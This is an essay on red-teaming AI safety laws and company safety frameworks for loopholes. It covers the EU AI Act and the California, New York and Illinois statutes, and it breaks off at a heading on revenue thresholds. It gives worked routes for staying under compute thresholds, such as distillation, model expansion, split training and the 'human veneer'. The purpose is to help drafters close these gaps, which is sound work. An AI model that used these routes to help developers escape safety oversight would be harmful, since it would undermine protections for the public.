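# Finding loopholes in AI safety laws and company safety frameworks

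## What a loophole is and which AI rules are at issue

A loophole is a way to comply with the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, the International Whaling Commission has banned commercial whaling since the 1980s, but the treaty behind the ban lets a member country issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan issued such permits to its own fleet, and the meat from the whales was sold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats the security writer Bruce Schneier's account that the fleet killed about 330 whales a year for "research".

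AI safety rules have similar loopholes. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the companies that build those models have published their own safety policies. All these texts depend on definitions, numerical thresholds, exemptions and clauses that let a company judge itself. A company can comply with the wording of any of these and still do what the drafters wanted to prevent. Some researchers and drafters have therefore begun to search the texts for loopholes, ideally before anyone adopts the texts.

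### Avoidance, evasion, avoision and gaps

The whaling ban helps distinguish several concepts that people tend to confuse. A country complies if it hunts no whales, or if it kills a few for research that can't be done without killing them. Avoidance is lawful conduct that escapes a rule's burden. Much of it is harmless, as when a whaling company sells its boats and takes up fishing. Evasion is an unlawful and usually concealed breach of a rule, such as hunting at night and falsifying the logbook. Avoision, a blend of the two words, is conduct between them that follows the letter of a law but defeats its intent. Japan's critics would call its research permits avoision. A gap is a case that a rule's purpose covers but its wording doesn't, whether or not anyone has exploited it. If the drafters had listed the protected species by name and forgotten one, the list would have a gap even if no ship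 ever hunted that species.

It may be unclear where avoision turns into breach until a court rules. In 2014 the International Court of Justice held that the permits for Japan's Antarctic whale hunt fell outside the research exemption. The Japanese government had run the hunt openly and presented it as compliant, but it was a violation. Japan designed a new research programme and resumed the hunt in late 2015.

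AI law has the same uncertainty and far fewer court rulings to reduce it. Yew and colleagues count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. They found little documentation of firms doing this in response to the EU's AI Act, which was still new in 2025, so they argued largely from precedents in other fields. Gaps are easier to document. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not cover a hacking incident at OpenAI. That is only a gap unless someone shows that OpenAI arranged its affairs to fall outside the law.

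Schneier compares loopholes in legal codes to vulnerabilities in computer code. A program follows its instructions whatever the programmer meant by them, so an attacker looks for an input the programmer did not foresee. Tax attorneys and accountants read statutes in much the same way, and Schneier likens them to "black-hat" hackers, who break into systems for their own ends. The comparison also suggests a defence called red teaming, in which security teams hire friendly attackers to break a system before hostile ones do. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a computer cannot refuse an instruction on the grounds that the result would be absurd. A judge can read a statute in light of its purpose, so a loophole is less useful where judges are willing to do that.

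### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of a standard. A rule in this sense specifies in advance what it covers. For example, California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A standard names a quality and leaves someone to judge afterwards whether the conduct had it. SB 53 also contains a standard, excusing a misleading statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and courts giving a standard its content afterwards.

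A rule with a numerical threshold is appealing because it is predictable. A company can check the number before it starts a training run, and a regulator can check it again later. But the company also knows exactly how far it can go, so if it wants to escape the law, it can design a model to finish just below the threshold. A vague standard such as "reasonable" prevents this because it has no exact line, but a company that sincerely wants to obey then cannot tell what is required. It may spend too much on caution, or it may adopt the reading it likes best and wait to see whether anyone sues. I expect the second to be common where regulators are few and cases are slow, so companies can game a vague standard through how they interpret it.

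Most provisions mix the two forms. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours, which is a rule. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred, which is a standard. A developer that wants more time will argue about when its belief became reasonable.

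Numerical rules have another weakness that better wording cannot fix. No instrument measures a model's risk directly, so legislators regulate a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany risk, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or the developer's revenue. Any threshold on an imperfect proxy makes two kinds of error. It covers some harmless models, perhaps a very large one with no dangerous skills, and misses some harmful ones, perhaps a small one trained on virology data. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but covers more harmless models, and raising it does the opposite. A threshold can avoid both errors only if every dangerous model scores higher on the proxy than every harmless one.

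California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need more legislation. They accepted this gap to spare small companies the burden. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The reviews matter because once duties depend on a number, companies have a reason to change the number without changing the risk, which tends to make it a worse proxy. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law.

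### The laws and the company frameworks

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one part covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. These providers must also test their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

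The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The better-known maximum of 7 percent or 35 million euros, which Yew and colleagues cite, applies to prohibited uses of AI.

Because the Act states these duties broadly, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that describes them in more detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while others must show it some other way.

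Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model above the compute threshold. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain listed types.

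A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that neglects its own duties to publish and report faces no civil penalty under that clause.

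One item in the penalty clause makes a large developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Companies had been writing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. A safety framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For instance, a company may promise certain protections before release if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company that broke such a promise used to risk mainly its reputation, but in California it now also risks a lawsuit.

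Under this arrangement, the regulated company writes part of its own regulation. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal use, but a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A cautious lawyer can reduce the company's legal risk by having it promise less or use vaguer terms. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

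There is a serious case for letting companies design their own risk practices. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design these practices and empowers government to verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. Both arguments make a stronger case for informing the government than for restraining companies, since verifying a weak promise shows only whether the company kept it. State officials in California now want to go further. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards, require independent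 testing and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, but they are still proposals, and SB 53 remains the law.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's definitions, including both thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Some of its wording is stricter than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, and it must file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model in the state. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and they also apply when a company breaches its own framework. The earlier version had allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

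Illinois followed with its own act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Its thresholds match California's and its penalties match New York's, but Illinois is the first of the three states to require a yearly independent audit. The engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the version before the final print, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result. However, the auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

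### Who looks for loopholes

Company lawyers have the most obvious motive to look for loopholes. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU Act could cost as much as 400,000 euros for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. A sum of 400,000 euros is trivial for the largest developers, who more probably want to avoid delay, disclosure and liability. But many lawyers who probe a text only want to know what it allows. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires one, to find and fix problems early. A trial audit takes the same close reading as a search for loopholes.

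Watchdog groups read the same texts to expose companies, and some have already accused OpenAI of departing from its own framework. These groups have a reason to describe every gap as misconduct, while companies have a reason to pass off misconduct as a difference of interpretation. Watchdog groups cannot sue a developer under the penalty clauses of the three state laws, which leave civil penalties to the attorney general. Regulators want clauses they can prove a company has broken, using evidence they can obtain, so they often prefer a crude number to a subtle standard.

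A gap in a statute may be an oversight, or it may be a concession made to get the bill signed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader predecessor of SB 53, before signing the narrower law. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Better drafting can fix an oversight, but closing a gap that was left as a concession takes more votes.

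## How to read a draft rule as an adversary would

A gap is easiest to close while the text is still a draft, whether it began as an oversight or a compromise. Several people read SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, as adversaries at that stage. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, published in the newsletter Out of Control in 2024, Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former US Federal Trade Commission official, played a prosecutor who wants a famous win. In his scenario, a security company's faulty update stops millions of Californian computers from booting and does $400 million of damage. The bill's threshold for "critical harm" was $500 million, but it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". The prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable to $500 million and pursues the developer of an AI model that had helped to check the code.

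Chilson opposed the bill and was looking for abuse by officials. He named other roles that a reviewer could play, including an auditor who follows the letter of the law while keeping the client happy, but did not work through them. The blog post *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* identified both potential loopholes for developers and potential overreach. A California State Assembly committee analysis proposed deleting the bill's "limited duty exemption", which let developers exempt models that they themselves had judged safe.

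Such readers find different loopholes depending on what they look for. A review with fixed steps makes the search depend less on the reader. The review described here has seven steps, and the middle ones come from the taxonomy of avoision that Yew and colleagues built for the EU AI Act. The worked example is the Act's definition of an "AI system".

### 1. State the rule's purpose

Before looking for loopholes, the drafters and reviewers should agree on a sentence or two stating which harm the rule should prevent. To write this statement, they need the recitals or legislative findings, the committee reports and, if possible, someone who attended the negotiations. Without it, reviewers cannot tell a loophole from a freedom the legislature meant to leave.

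The AI Act's purpose is harder to state because its first recital lists both promoting innovation and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights as aims. A company that escapes a duty may serve one aim and defeat the other. Recital 12 is more helpful on the definition, since it separates AI systems from "simpler traditional software" and from systems that run only on rules written by people. A workable statement of the purpose would be that the Act should cover software that can harm people's health, safety or rights and whose makers did not write out by hand how it reaches its results. The definition attracted much lobbying, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), so some omissions may be deliberate.

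### 2. Split the text into parts

A lawyer who knows the cross-references should sort the provisions under seven headings:

- scope: whom the rule covers, and where
- definitions
- thresholds
- exemptions
- categories that carry heavier or lighter duties
- assessor: who decides whether a duty applies or whether a company has met it
- remedy: what follows a breach

The lawyer needs the full text of the rule, including its annexes, and any official guidance. Sorting the rule's parts is useful because companies escape them in different ways, such as changing a number to get under a threshold or changing a description to qualify for an exemption.

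The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and can thereby influence its surroundings. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, but a system must have the other six elements, so a company escapes the definition if it removes any one of them. Useful software can hardly work without a machine, an objective, an output or an effect, which leaves autonomy and inference as the elements to attack. The company first judges whether its own product meets the definition, and national authorities can challenge that judgement later.

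### 3. Estimate what compliance costs and what escape would save

This step needs an economist and a compliance manager from the kind of company the rule covers. They need cost studies, the dates when duties begin, the fines and a guess at the chance of getting caught. A company can expect to save money by escaping the rule if C > R + pF, where C is the cost of complying, R the cost of the escape route, F the fine and p the probability that the company has to pay it.

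Yew and colleagues cite two estimates of C, 400,000 euros and 17 percent of development costs. Both originate in a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies for the Commission in late 2020, but the study's qualifications have since been dropped. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, and only if the company doesn't already meet any of the requirements. The study assumed that 10 percent of AI systems would bear the cost.

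The 400,000 euros came from a rival think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave it as the upper limit for a business with 10 million euros of turnover and one high-risk product. CEPS believes the Center added two numbers from the original study: 330,000 euros, the top estimate for setting up a quality management system (the documented procedures by which a company controls its products), and 71,400 euros for a year's upkeep. Mueller defended counting the full set-up cost, but Commission staff called that "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Yew and colleagues cite the EU's Medical Devices Regulation as one of two sources for the figure, apparently by mistake.

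These estimates describe the 2021 proposal and cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that frontier companies build. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026), so escaping them saves little today. Most AI systems have no duties under the Act, so their makers gain nothing by escaping the definition.

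As a rough calculation, suppose a company with 10 million euros of turnover sells software for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use, and has no quality management system. Ignoring the Act's other duties, compliance would cost 330,000 euros at the start and 71,400 a year. If the company could escape the high-risk duties by paying three people 50,000 euros each to review every ranking, that would cost 150,000 euros a year, which is cheaper than compliance for about four years and more expensive after that. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the maximum rate that Data Protection Report gives for high-risk duties, would be 300,000 euros. A one-in-ten chance of paying it adds an expected 30,000 euros to the cost of escape and brings the break-even point to just under four years. If the customers' own recruiters already read every ranking, escape costs almost nothing and stays cheaper than compliance.

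### 4. Generate escape routes for each part

An engineer, a product manager and a lawyer with corporate clients should each list ways around the rule on their own, then compare lists. The drafters should stay out of the room. The group needs the sorted text, the cost estimates and a file of precedents from other fields. Software can suggest more ways around the rule. For each part of the text, the group should look for the smallest change to a product, contract or description that would remove the duty.

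Yew and colleagues' three tiers are useful prompts here. They range from ways to escape the whole Act to ways to only lighten its burden.

Routes in the scope tier put a product outside the Act. In the best-known example, the "human veneer", a company places a person between the AI system and the outcome, so that the software only gives advice that the person can ignore. The company then argues that the product runs partly "on humans" and has no real autonomy, and so is not an AI system. But people tend to over-rely on such advice, so the risk may be as high as it would be without the person. In a variant that Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI-washing", a company wraps the AI in conventional rule-based software and presents the whole product as traditional programming.

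Their precedent for this tier is European seed breeding. EU rules on genetically modified crops are so strict that only one application for planting succeeded in two decades (Burk 2015, *Perverse Innovation*). Seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which change a plant's genes at random but fall outside these rules. Some of the resulting crops had to come off the market because they contained raised levels of natural toxins.

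In the exemptions tier, the company stays within the Act's scope but claims one of its exceptions. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, without clearly excluding commercial research, so a company could label early product work as science. Japan set a precedent by issuing scientific permits for whaling. Yew and colleagues add a less successful example from US patent law, where several defendants who were pursuing revenue claimed an exception for experimental use and lost.

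The categories tier covers companies that accept that the Act applies to them but seek lighter duties. The Act treats educational systems as high-risk, at least when they grade students or decide on admission. A company could present such a product as a general-purpose AI model that is also useful in schools. Yew and colleagues judge that even general-purpose models with systemic risk have fewer duties than high-risk systems. They point out that Google and Anthropic already offer general-purpose products for education, though that does not show that either company wanted to avoid a duty. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose can become its legal provider, so a school that used the model for grading might take on duties it is badly placed to fulfil.

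The precedent for this tier is Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which the company designed so that US environmental rules treated it as a "light truck", with easier requirements than a passenger car. Yew and colleagues add that Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the rear seats to change their category. This second claim is uncertain. Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a summary of the article they cite, mentions only the car's design, and the seat story closely matches a case against Ford.

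For the applicant-ranking software, the exercise yields the human veneer and the rule-based wrapper. The Commission's guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods from the definition, so the company could also replace its neural network with a logistic regression, a formula that weights a few inputs to produce a probability.

### 5. Test each route

Someone who did not propose the route should test it, ideally with a litigator arguing the regulator's side. The tester needs the official guidance, any court rulings and the cost estimates to check the route against the three conditions that Yew and colleagues set for avoision: it complies with the letter of the rule, goes against its intent and makes economic sense. If the route breaks the letter, it is evasion, and the remedy is enforcement. If it respects the intent, it is ordinary avoidance and may even be welcome. Burk gives the example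 of patents, where competitors who "invent around" a claim sometimes produce something better. If the route saves no money, the rule needs no repair unless costs change.

The Ford case shows how uncertain it can be whether conduct complies with the letter of a rule. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*, the government alleged that between 2009 and 2013 Ford imported cargo vans from Turkey with temporary rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, paid a duty of 2.5 percent instead of 25, and removed the seats right after customs. Ford won at first in the trade court. An appeals court then dismissed the seats as a mere "artifice", as Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo* (2024) reports. About half of the $365 million settlement was unpaid duty and the rest was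 penalties. Ford settled without a finding of liability, but a reviewer in 2009 who had marked the route "complies with the letter" would have been too confident.

The human veneer has a similar weakness. The European Commission reads the autonomy element as excluding only systems that work with full manual human involvement. Under that reading, software that produces a recommendation by itself has enough autonomy, even if a person supplied the input. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for humans to evaluate. The rule-based wrapper has the same problem, because the exclusion for basic data processing applies only if no learning took place at any stage of the system's life. The Commission adopted the final guidelines in July 2025, a month after Yew and colleagues presented their paper and urged lawmakers to clarify that veneers are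 within scope. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Logistic regression has a better chance of falling outside the definition. The European Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", and systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The company would cite those passages. A regulator would answer that the examples concern tasks such as weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, and that the Commission warns against applying the definition "mechanically". It is clearer that using regression to avoid the rule would defeat its intent, since a regression fitted to past hiring decisions can reproduce their bias just as a neural network can. The company would also have an economic reason to use the simpler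 model if it ranks applicants nearly as well.

### 6. Rank the routes by harm, likelihood and ease

Enforcement staff should rank the routes by harm, likelihood and ease, together with someone who knows the market. They need to know how many people the product affects and how many companies could copy each route. Harm is the damage a route would do if it became common. Likelihood depends on the savings and the legal risk. Ease depends on the time, money and skill that the change takes. An easy route deserves extra weight because competitors will copy it.

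| Route for applicant-ranking software | Harm | Likelihood | Ease | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with a logistic regression | High, if past bias carries over | Medium, because the exclusion is unclear | High | 1 |
| Add a human reviewer | High, if reviewers defer to the software | Low, given the Commission's reading | High where recruiters already review | 2 |
| Wrap the model in rule-based software | High, because the model still does the ranking | Low, for the same reason | Medium | 3 |

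These judgements are based on the text alone and should be revised in light of evidence of actual behaviour, though there is little so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found that 1,394 of more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications mention the Act. Nine of these claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of the nine relied on a compute threshold of 10^23 operations, which comes from non-binding Commission guidelines rather than the Act itself. This looks more like confusion than a deliberate attempt to avoid the Act. But companies seldom discuss their legal strategy in public, so the low count is weak evidence that they are not using such routes.

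### 7. Record the result

One named official in the drafting office should keep a log. Each entry should include the clause and the version of the draft, a description of the route that an outsider could follow, the kind of company that would use it, the estimated saving, the result of each test, the priority, and whether the route is a hypothesis or something a company has done. The log should also keep rejected routes, with the reasons. For example, the entry for the human veneer would read "fails the letter on the Commission's 2025 guidelines; reopen if the Court of Justice reads autonomy more narrowly". Whether to publish the log is a separate decision.

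### Where reviews go wrong

Reviewers often share the drafter's assumptions. Chilson complained that supporters of SB 1047 assumed officials would enforce the law reasonably, and so never tested what an unreasonable official could do. His own two scenarios missed the opposite problem, a developer who tries to escape the bill. Even a clever team drawn from one side will probably miss half of the problems.

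Other reviews produce a long list without showing which loopholes matter most. Yew and colleagues describe more than a dozen strategies and order them by how much of the Act a company would escape. A regulator with a small staff cannot tell from that order which strategy would hurt the most people or which one companies will try first. Yew and colleagues also present the strategies as hypotheses and expect that court rulings may make some of them implausible.

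Reviewers who enjoy looking for loopholes also tend to list ones that no company would pay to use. A company that already has a quality management system would not hire three reviewers at 150,000 euros a year to save 71,400 euros of upkeep. A reviewer who took the 400,000 euro estimate at face value would also overestimate how hard companies would try to escape the rule, because many of them would save only a fraction of that sum.

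## Testing compute, cost and revenue thresholds

Numerical thresholds are the easiest provisions to test because a reviewer can calculate which models fall on each side. The hard part is deciding what to count. If a rule allows a company to leave part of the work out of the total, the company can get below the threshold without changing its model.

### How to estimate training compute

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP), with a short formula:

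C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. A finished model generating text skips the adjustment, so it needs only about two per token.

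Even this formula can give the wrong answer if it is applied to the wrong parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with 37 billion parameters and 6 × 10^25 with 671 billion. The lower figure is right because only the parameters used for a token add to the computation. A regulator who used the total parameter count would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

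The formula covers only the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well, so the company also has to add the operations for generating the attempts and learning from them. A company can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use. The two methods can give different totals, for example because chips often repeat a calculation to save memory.

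### What each law counts

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "the cumulative amount of computation used" to train a model. According to Recital 111, this total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

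The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models add two more compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute its training used. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the training compute it uses for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Both tests are indicative, so the Commission can depart from them.

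California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" towards its threshold of 10^26. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data.

Europe's compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that, at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold and no known model exceeded the Californian one.

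### Distillation, with numbers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher then writes 20 trillion tokens of training text at two operations per parameter per token, which takes another 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on that text takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

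| What the regulator counts | Total FLOP | EU threshold (10^25) | California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| The same, plus generating the text | 5.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 2.3 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

California's law probably doesn't cover the student. The student starts with fresh parameters, so it is hard to describe as a modification of the teacher, and nothing else in the definition clearly includes the teacher's compute. The attorney general could argue that writing the training text is part of training, but that would bring the total to only 5.2 × 10^25, still below the threshold.

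This student exceeds the EU threshold however its compute is counted, though only just if the count is limited to its own training. If it had 50 billion parameters instead of 100 billion, that training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Whether the student exceeded the threshold would then depend on the recital on synthetic data, because generating the text adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the Act does not settle whether to count the teacher's own training when the teacher itself is below the threshold.

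They estimate that reusing a model in this way cuts the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. At the upper end, the 100-billion-parameter student could match a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train in the ordinary way, which California's law would cover. The estimate is rough because it rests on experiments designed for other purposes.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this route by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the student in the example costs about $17 million to train, so that version would have covered it. The final act copies California's threshold, which has no clause for distilled models.

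Distillation saves the company no compute overall, because someone still has to train the teacher. But companies have an ordinary commercial reason to do it. In the example, the student costs about a tenth as much to run per token as the teacher. Releasing a distilled model is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted to escape a law.

A company can also use synthetic data without distilling a whole model, for example by having a model rewrite web pages or invent mathematics problems. Europe counts the compute used to generate this data, but California's definition does not mention it. If the company buys the data from an outside supplier, it may not know how much compute the supplier used, so a rule that counts this compute also needs a way to estimate it.

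### Building on an existing model

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that has a model below the compute threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer instead continues training the old model, using additional compute that is also below the threshold on its own. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, it was unclear whether the two amounts had to be added together. SB 53 and the AI Act both add them, so this route no longer works for a developer that builds on its own model.

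This loophole may still work in Europe for a company that builds on someone else's model. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company added only 32 percent of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third test, and the first company's model never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider, since the test is only indicative.

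The one-third limit is also generous to modifiers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning that uses 15 percent or more. However, a 2 percent gain is small, and the Commission wanted to catch only significant changes. A lower limit would also turn many more modifiers into providers.

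In model expansion, the developer adds layers or widens existing ones, then continues training, so the larger model inherits what the smaller one learned. Both laws count the compute from both stages. However, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training from scratch, so a model that would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP might need only 2.9 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25. It would then fall below California's threshold even if the company counted every operation. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the count for the estimated saving, but that estimate would be more open to dispute than a measured count.

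### Spending the compute after training

A developer can also train a smaller model and have it work longer on each question, either by writing out long chains of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Neither the EU threshold nor California's counts the compute used to run a model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of this compute than is normally economical can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

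On these figures, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might perform some tasks like one trained with 2 × 10^26 if it used more compute per answer. Each answer would cost at least 100 times more, which would be ruinous for a free chatbot with millions of users but affordable for a few valuable tasks, such as finding flaws in a bank's software. A regulator would also worry most about a capable model doing those tasks. Counting compute at the time of use would be difficult because the total depends on the customers, so the developer does not know it at release.

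### Splitting the work and releasing the base

Companies might also avoid SB 53's definition of a "frontier developer" by splitting a model's training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to another, which adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold to train such a model, and neither company has done so or intends to. The law adds affiliates together for revenue but not for compute, so the wording seems to allow this even if both companies have the same owner. A court might still treat them as one developer if the same managers directed all the work.

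This split achieves less in Europe because the first company is already far above 10^25 FLOP and still has the systemic-risk duties. The second company adds only 22 percent of the original compute, so it has no duties as a provider under the one-third test.

A developer could also try to stay under a compute threshold by publishing a half-finished model for anyone to download, then continuing to train it and counting only the later training. This fails under both laws because they count the original training run whether or not the developer released the result. (The EU's exemptions for open-source models are separate from this count.) The tactic would work under an accounting rule that ignored all freely available resources, which is tempting because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind everything on the internet. If an unrelated company downloads the model and continues the training,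 California's definition again counts only the compute that company itself used.

### When the law covers the developer

The result of the worked example on distillation changes if the law covers the company as well as the model. The company used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train the teacher, so it is a frontier developer under SB 53 even if it never sells access to the teacher. If its revenue is high enough, it also needs a safety framework. But it must publish a report only for each new frontier model, and the student is not one. The company can therefore keep the teacher in-house and release the student without that report.

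If the company instead buys the 20 trillion tokens from the teacher's owner, it gets an identical student but uses only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP itself. It is then not a frontier developer, and SB 53 places no duties on it.

A legislature could attach every duty to the developer, so that a company with one frontier model had to report on all its models. This would cover a student model distilled from a larger one, but also a small translation tool. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families", because closely related models often behave alike. A family could include a teacher model and everything distilled from it. The paper leaves open how to define a family in practice, so a company would have reason to argue that its student model belonged to a different one.

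### Revenue, affiliates and cost

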